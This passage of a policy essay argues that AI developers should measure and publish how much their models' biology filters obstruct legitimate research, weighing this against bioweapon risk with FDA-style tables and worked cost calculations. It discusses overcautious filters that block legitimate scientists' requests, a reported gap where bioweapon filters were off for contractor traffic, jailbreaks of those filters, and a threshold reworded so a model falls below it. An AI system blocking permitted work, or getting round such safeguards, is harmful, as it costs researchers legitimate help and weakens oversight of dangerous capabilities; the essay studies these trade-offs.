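Mahato also keeps four results separate: accuracy on ordinary biology, interference with legitimate requests, how much more often the system interferes with risky requests than with harmless ones, and how many hazardous-knowledge questions it answers correctly. With a single combined score, a developer could offset blocking a third of legitimate biology requests by doing well on another measure. Mahato warns that none of the four shows whether a safeguard makes a biological attack less likely.

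The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that assessing risk more thoroughly would make unnecessary safeguards less likely and so enable more of AI's benefits. On this view, biologists whose questions the filters block have as much to gain from better hazard tests as from a benefit section.

### Measurement by people who don't sell the model

Any of these figures is more credible if someone other than the developer produces it. Outside evaluators already do this for hazard. When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections when it finds mistakes or changes its mind. An evaluator of benefit could work the same way. It might recruit trained scientists, give the model to a randomly chosen half, and publish the hours saved on a common experiment, even if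 the result is zero.

Such a trial would be expensive for a university but not for a large developer. With the 90 or so people per group that a trial of a routine task would need, a two-day experiment, and the $200 an hour that OpenAI has used to price expert work,

cost of participants' time = 180 people × 16 hours × $200 = $576,000,

before the cost of laboratories and staff. A developer could pay into a common fund without choosing the evaluator or the tasks. If it paid an evaluator directly, the evaluator would have a reason to keep its customer happy.

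Slow trials are less of a problem when measuring benefit than when measuring hazard. Safeguards have to be ready on the day of release, but nobody is harmed if the benefit figure for last year's model appears in this year's report. Outside evaluators would have to test the version that scientists can buy, because the unfiltered version that hazard evaluators often receive would exaggerate the benefit to biologists whose questions the filters block.

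Government institutes have started to agree on how to report evaluations in general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) as part of a series with European and Singaporean contributors, recommends stating what an evaluation is for and which uses it is meant to inform, and documenting the metrics, data and procedure. These recommendations are not specific to danger, and a claim that a model saves chemists three hours would be much easier to judge if it came with the same details.

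### Extending STREAM

STREAM, the most detailed standard for biology sections, has 28 criteria, none of them on benefit. The criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation. A reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues drew up the standard after consulting 23 experts, some at AI companies. STREAM covers only tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities that use a fixed set of questions or tasks, and leaves uplift trials and red-teaming largely to later versions.

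McCaslin and colleagues expect that they could extend STREAM fairly easily to cybersecurity or to AI that improves itself. They do not propose extending it to benefit, but most of its criteria would transfer. Readers of a benefit test also need to know how many questions it had, who graded the answers, how uncertain the score is and how well people did. Other criteria would need a different answer for benefit. For example, STREAM has a criterion on which safeguards were active during the test. A hazard test is usually most informative with none active, whereas a benefit test should leave on every filter that a customer would face. A report that has to state which result would rule out a danger could also state which result would have shown that the model was no help.

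The extra work would be modest, because many criteria take only a few sentences and developers should already have the information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before STREAM. Reviewers could assess existing benefit claims in the same way, without waiting for developers to adopt a standard. STREAM also lets developers withhold sensitive details if they give them to an independent body that confirms this in the report, and a laboratory's trade secrets could be handled the same way.

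A reporting standard could still make weak evidence look respectable. STREAM grades the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could comply even if its tests were badly flawed. Developers have more reason to exploit this for benefit, since a high figure helps to sell the model. Suppose that a developer runs 20 comparisons with its previous model and there is no real improvement on any of them. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck,

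chance of at least one apparent improvement = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The developer could then document that one result perfectly and leave out the other 19. An extended standard would therefore need to require developers to register their benefit tests with an outside body in advance and publish all the results. STREAM doesn't require this for benefit claims today.

### The drug regulator's table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to weigh benefit against risk whenever it approves a drug. US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective. As the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains, every drug can have adverse effects, so "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks. *Applied behavioral and decision sciences* traces the agency's present format to 2007, when the Institute of Medicine recommended a more systematic approach. The FDA committed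 to the new framework in 2012.

The framework is a table with four main rows, for the condition, current treatments, benefit, and risk and its management. One column gives the evidence and its uncertainties, and another gives the conclusions and reasons. A final part combines these into an overall judgement.

MDMA (official drug name midomafetamine) is a useful example because the case for approving it failed. Lykos Therapeutics wanted approval to use it with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). FDLI's *From Secret Tests to Therapy Trials* (2025) reports how the FDA's advisers voted. The table below sorts the main points into the rows the FDA uses, but the agency did not fill it in.

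| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | PTSD can disable people for years | Serious |
| Current treatments | Psychotherapy and antidepressants, which do not help everyone | Patients need more options |
| Benefit | Symptoms improved in trials, but most participants could guess whether they had received the drug | Advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show effectiveness |
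| Risk and its management | Raised blood pressure, possible abuse and gaps in the safety data, with a proposed programme of restrictions | Serious concerns remained |
| Overall judgement | All of the above | Advisers voted 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and the FDA declined to approve the drug in August 2024 |

Two advisers accepted that the drug worked, but only one thought its benefits outweighed its risks. At least one adviser must therefore have accepted that the drug worked but judged the benefit too small or too uncertain to justify the risks. A report that gave only the risks, or only the trial results, could not have recorded that opinion.

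The FDA publishes no formula for combining the rows. FDA staff describe the assessment as "a qualitative exercise grounded in the quantification of various data". *Strategy for communicating benefit-risk decisions* examined the agency's assessment of the cancer drug ziv-aflibercept and found no record of how much weight each benefit and risk had received, though the FDA approved the drug in 2012, before it built the framework into its review templates. For harder decisions, the FDA can add a numerical analysis, and *Quantitative benefit-risk analysis for prophylactic vaccines* discusses how to do so for vaccines.

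An AI developer could borrow the rows fairly directly. The condition would become a research problem, and current treatments would become the tools scientists already have, including competitors' models. Risk management would cover filters and verified access. The FDA sometimes approves a drug only for patients in whom the benefits outweigh the risks, and OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations. The risk-benefit determination in Anthropic's policy corresponds to the overall judgement, but the policy doesn't require evidence for the benefit row.

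### Where drugs and models differ

A drug's benefits and harms fall mostly on the same patients. But the strangers harmed in an attack never agreed to the model's release, so a favourable judgement in the last row would not answer their objection.

The FDA has some experience weighing harm to people other than the patient. It considers disease transmission when it reviews vaccines and other products for communicable diseases. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, accidental exposure and overdose among people who never had a prescription. An AI model is more like an opioid than a cancer drug in this respect, but catastrophic biological attacks using AI are too rare to count the way opioid misuse can be counted.

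A drug's risks are also easier to limit by testing. If a trial sees no case of some harm among n patients, the highest rate that remains compatible with this, at the usual 95% confidence, is

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a side effect appears in none of 3,000 patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 0.1%. For ten years without an attack, the same limit on the yearly risk is about 26%, assuming that the risk was constant. The risk row for an AI model therefore has to rely on proxies and judgement, however good the benefit row becomes.

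The FDA also judges a drug for a stated use, whereas scientists use a general model for thousands of purposes, so a developer would have to choose a few and state that it had done so. A drug company submits its evidence to a regulator that can refuse approval, while an AI developer usually fills in the table and makes the decision itself. The table would show readers how the developer reasoned, but it would not make the developer's judgment impartial.

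### A specimen of a two-sided section

The table below is an illustration that uses a fictional model and invented numbers. It has no total because the benefit and risk results measure different things. It names who measured each result so that readers can allow for bias.

| Item | Weapons-relevant side | Legitimate side | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 62% on virology troubleshooting without safeguards, against 40% for experts | 51% on routine laboratory troubleshooting with safeguards on, against 55% for experts | Developer, with outside checks |
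| Trial with people | Novices 1.3 times as likely to finish a harmless stand-in task (95% interval 0.8 to 2.1) | Trained scientists save 5 hours per cloning experiment (95% interval 1 to 9) | University group, paid from a common fund |
| Fixed test prompts | 88% of dangerous requests refused | 6% of harmless requests refused | Outside evaluator |
| Use in the past six months | Confirmed misuse, reported privately to a government institute | 18,000 legitimate requests blocked, or 1.8% of the total, mostly in virology | Developer, with outsiders reading a sample |
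| Main uncertainty | Whether the stand-in task predicts success with a real weapon | Whether the saved hours lead to any treatment | Developer and evaluators |
| Judgement | High capability, with filters required | Useful enough to offer virologists verified access | Developer, with written reasons and any dissent |

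## Whether benefit figures would change a decision

A developer could quantify both the hazards and the benefits of a model and still do what it had already planned. Whether the benefit figures matter depends on the decision. A developer decides whether to release a model at all, how much its filters should block, which users may work without them, and whether to publish the weights. Each decision involves weighing a different benefit against a different part of the risk.

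### The expected harm from a novel weapon

In its February risk report, Anthropic described the risk of a novel biological weapon only in words. Somebody with resources would have to attempt one, succeed, and then use it or let it escape, and Anthropic called the whole sequence "highly unlikely". The August report has numbers for each step. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. For one attacker,

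lowest risk = 1% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 200,000 per decade

highest risk = 10% × 10% × 20% = 1 in 500 per decade.

The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the figure for one attacker, which would fit ten potential attackers, but thezvi gives no number and asks how many attackers there are supposed to be. thezvi's summary is also unclear on whether the range covers the total risk of such a weapon or only the part that AI adds. The two could differ greatly, because Anthropic's February report cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist.

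Expressing the risk in money requires an estimate of what a pandemic costs. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), whom Anthropic quotes, put the output lost to COVID-19 by 2024 at $13.8 trillion. In mid-2020, the United Nations forecast a loss of $8.5 trillion. According to thezvi, Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

| Risk per decade | Cost of the pandemic | Expected harm per year |
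|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $8.5 trillion | $43 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | $13.8 trillion | $69 million |
| 1 in 50 | $13.8 trillion | $28 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $138 trillion | $276 billion |

With the cost fixed at $13.8 trillion, the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. If the cost varies too, the highest is about 6,500 times the lowest. These figures leave out deaths, which Glennerster and colleagues put at 7–13 million for COVID-19. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, included illness and death and estimated the cost at about $16 trillion for the United States alone.

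Someone who thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 100 per decade, rather than the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 1 in 1,000. The low end adds almost nothing to the average, so expected harm depends mostly on how likely one thinks the high end is. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low. Given the historical record, thezvi would expect large states to make an attempt more often than this if they thought they could succeed, and considers the estimate for use far too low, especially for accidents. With ten attackers, increasing the chance of an attempt from 10% to 50% would raise the top of the range from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10.

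*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, has a similar calculation for lone attackers, and it does isolate what AI adds. In its scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with science degrees who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths and about $100 billion in expected damage a year. The result depends on whether AI provides that much uplift. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of it among novices using mid-2025 models, but they did not test planning or later models.

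### Release

Suppose one developer's models account for a tenth of the risk of a novel weapon. The tenth is invented, but estimating the developer's marginal risk requires some such share. If a pandemic cost $13.8 trillion, the models would add between $7 million and $2.8 billion a year in expected harm.

Now suppose that the models save 10,000 scientists an hour a week each. At $200 an hour and 50 weeks a year,

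benefit = 10,000 × 50 × $200 = $100 million a year.

Over a decade that is $1 billion, so the benefit equals the harm if

overall risk = $1 billion ÷ (1/10 × $13.8 trillion) = about 1 in 1,400 per decade.

If the benefit turned out to be ten times as large, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 140. That figure and the original break-even risk are both well inside Anthropic's range. The better estimate would change the answer for a reader who puts the risk at, say, 1 in 500, but not for one who puts it at 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000.

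The benefit would have to be reliably above $2.8 billion a year to justify release at every point in the range. That would take about 280,000 scientists each saving an hour a week, which isn't absurd. If the weapon were ten times as damaging as COVID-19, it would take 2.8 million scientists. The harm figure is so uncertain that even a fairly accurate benefit figure may not settle whether release is justified.

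Developers can also usually release a model with some or all of its biology capabilities blocked. Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost all biology, but programmers and lawyers could still use it, so its value to biologists hardly affected the case for release. Biology benefits matter much more for deciding how soon and how far the company should relax the filters.

Anthropic's release decisions don't seem to depend on medical benefit either. In August it disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company describes it as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised or too dangerous, or that Anthropic may not want to speed up its competitors. Nobody has mentioned any ability to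 find drug targets as a reason to release it.

The wording of a threshold may matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give relevant attackers significant uplift but finds that they don't meet the new threshold, though on a plain reading they might have met the old one. thezvi expects any leading developer to rewrite or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If so, the developer is judging what caution is worth, and a published benefit estimate would at least let outsiders see part of that judgement.

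### How strict the filters should be

Anthropic has already written that benefit could decide how far its filters extend. In February, its strongest filters targeted known weapons, and it had not extended them to everything that might help with a novel one. It said that doing so "could have serious costs to society" by slowing beneficial research in the life sciences, but it gave no estimate of those costs. It was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society.

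Anthropic sharply tightened its filters for Fable 5 in June and has since relaxed them more than once, without publishing a figure for the value of the research they blocked. When it first applied stronger protections, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called them "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

Consider a narrow filter that removes 90% of the risk the models add. The 90% is not far from Anthropic's own expectation in 2025, when it predicted that publicly known and highly effective ways around its filters would exist on at most one day in five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of none in the previous six months or more, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix some that testers found privately. Using the same range of harm as before,

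harm prevented = 90% × ($7 million to $2.8 billion) = $6 million to $2.5 billion a year.

Suppose the filter blocks 350,000 legitimate requests a year and a weaker model answers them instead. If the weaker model gets seven more answers wrong in every hundred, about the gap in protocol troubleshooting between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and each wrong answer wastes an hour, then

research lost = 350,000 × 7% × $200 = $4.9 million a year.

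The filter is worth having at every point in the range. If the true loss were twice as large, it would still be worth having everywhere except near the very bottom.

A broader filter might remove 95% of the risk but block forty times as many legitimate requests, which raises the loss to $196 million. Compared with the narrow filter,

extra harm prevented = 5% × ($7 million to $2.8 billion) = $0.35 million to $140 million a year

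extra research lost = $196 million − $4.9 million = about $191 million a year.

The broader filter isn't worth using at any overall risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. A developer that had measured how much research each filter blocks could reach this conclusion without a more precise estimate of the risk.

These results depend on the invented numbers. If the pandemic cost ten times as much, the broader filter would prevent up to $1.4 billion of extra harm and would be the better choice near the top of the range. But the developer can reduce the uncertainty about a filter's cost, perhaps to within a factor of two or three, by reading a sample of blocked requests and timing some scientists. Nobody can reduce the uncertainty about a novel weapon that much by next year. To choose between two filters, the developer also needs to consider only the risk that one stops and the other doesn't, which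 may be a small part of the total.

### Who gets access

Developers can reduce how much a strict filter obstructs legitimate work by exempting people they trust. By February, Anthropic had granted one large life-science company up to 10,000 exemptions and had exempted a few hundred other users. A separate government product, for people with American security clearances, had no filter requirement and no fixed limit on users. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations rather than their whole workforce, and it considers whether an organisation's activities could increase harm. Users qualify by having a legitimate business need. OpenAI goes further with GPT-Rosalind by requiring applicants to show that their research has public benefit.

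If exemptions for 10,000 scientists were worth $100 million a year, they would pay for themselves as long as

added yearly chance of a $13.8 trillion pandemic < $100 million ÷ $13.8 trillion = about 1 in 138,000.

Developers could not measure such a small probability, but they can still compare applicants. Suppose a vaccine laboratory and a company that wants help writing biology quizzes pass the same security checks. The developer has no reason to think one riskier than the other, and the vaccine laboratory would gain far more from an exemption. If the developer has time to vet only one this month, even a crude estimate of benefit is enough to choose between them.

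Vetting matters as much as benefit, though, and Anthropic discovered a large gap in it this year. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where people give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, exchanged some 133 million messages with models this way. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic had a model search the transcripts. Staff then read 62 flagged transcripts from outside its own teams and deliberate testing, along with a sample of 30 that came from testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

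That is somewhat reassuring. But if none of 50,000 people was dangerous, the true share of dangerous people could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely, and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. A benefit figure for the vetted scientists would not have helped find the unfiltered contractors.

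### Whether to publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the filter, so the extra risk is the harm the filter was preventing. In the example above, that harm is between $6 million and $2.5 billion a year. To justify publication, the developer would need a benefit of that size from openness itself, such as use by hospitals that can run the model only on their own computers. Time that scientists would also save with the hosted version doesn't count toward that benefit.

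Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises this problem about specialised biological design tools, most of which are already open-source and have no safeguards. If new evidence next year moved the estimated risk from the bottom of the range to the top, a company hosting its model could withdraw it, limiting the expected harm at the higher rate to one year. If the weights had been published, that harm would continue until people stopped using the model or defences improved.

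The estimated benefit would therefore have to be larger to decide this question than to choose a filter. But if an equally capable model can already be downloaded, even a modest benefit from openness could be enough.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Many people distrust such calculations because nobody can check the probabilities. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so by publication. Outsiders have examined a related judgement, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 stays below the threshold for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, on LessWrong, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it relies too heavily on the subjective assessments of a few experts. A probability based on similar evidence can't be much more reliable.

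The evidence is also mixed. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few people with the skill want to use it, or that skill isn't enough. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments overstate the need for hands-on experience and so create false reassurance. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case involving its Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit copying. Some people are evidently attempting biological misuse, but we can't estimate from this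 how many would attempt a novel weapon.

Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement, however. A developer that chose the broader filter in the example, knowing what it cost, would be acting as if the overall risk were at least

$1.91 billion per decade ÷ (5% × 1/10 × $13.8 trillion) = about 1 in 36 per decade,

which is higher than anything in Anthropic's range. The developer might have good reasons for believing that, or it might never have considered what its filter implied. The calculation is useful for finding out which, even if nobody trusts the 1 in 36 as a forecast. Anthropic already uses similar reasoning to choose which threats to study, sometimes making rough estimates of expected damage, but in February it didn't publish them.

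A more basic objection is that the calculation treats a dollar of a scientist's time as equal to a dollar of loss to a stranger who never agreed to the risk. One reply is to give the stranger's loss more weight, which can change the result. If the developer multiplies that loss by ten, the broader filter becomes worthwhile near the top of the range.

Somebody who refuses to trade any risk for benefit could instead set a maximum acceptable risk to strangers and require every filter to meet it. If more than one filter did, the developer would have good reason to choose the one that blocks the least research, and would need to measure how much each one blocks. This figure is useful even to people who think no benefit could justify more risk, though the model's total benefit would be irrelevant to them.

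Scientists may also be able to get the same help from a competitor. If another company's model would have saved them 90% as much time, the $100 million benefit shrinks to $10 million. Attackers can switch models too, so the risk the developer adds also shrinks. If the benefit and the risk shrink by the same proportion, comparing them gives the same result as before.

A competitor's model may not reduce the strict filter's protection and its burden on research equally. If the competitor has an equally good model and no filter, attackers and scientists can both go elsewhere, and the developer's strict filter matters little to either. If the competitor instead blocks dangerous requests just as reliably but answers ordinary ones, only scientists can go elsewhere, so the strict filter protects people while barely hindering research. But the competitor has then shown that a narrower filter would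 have been enough.
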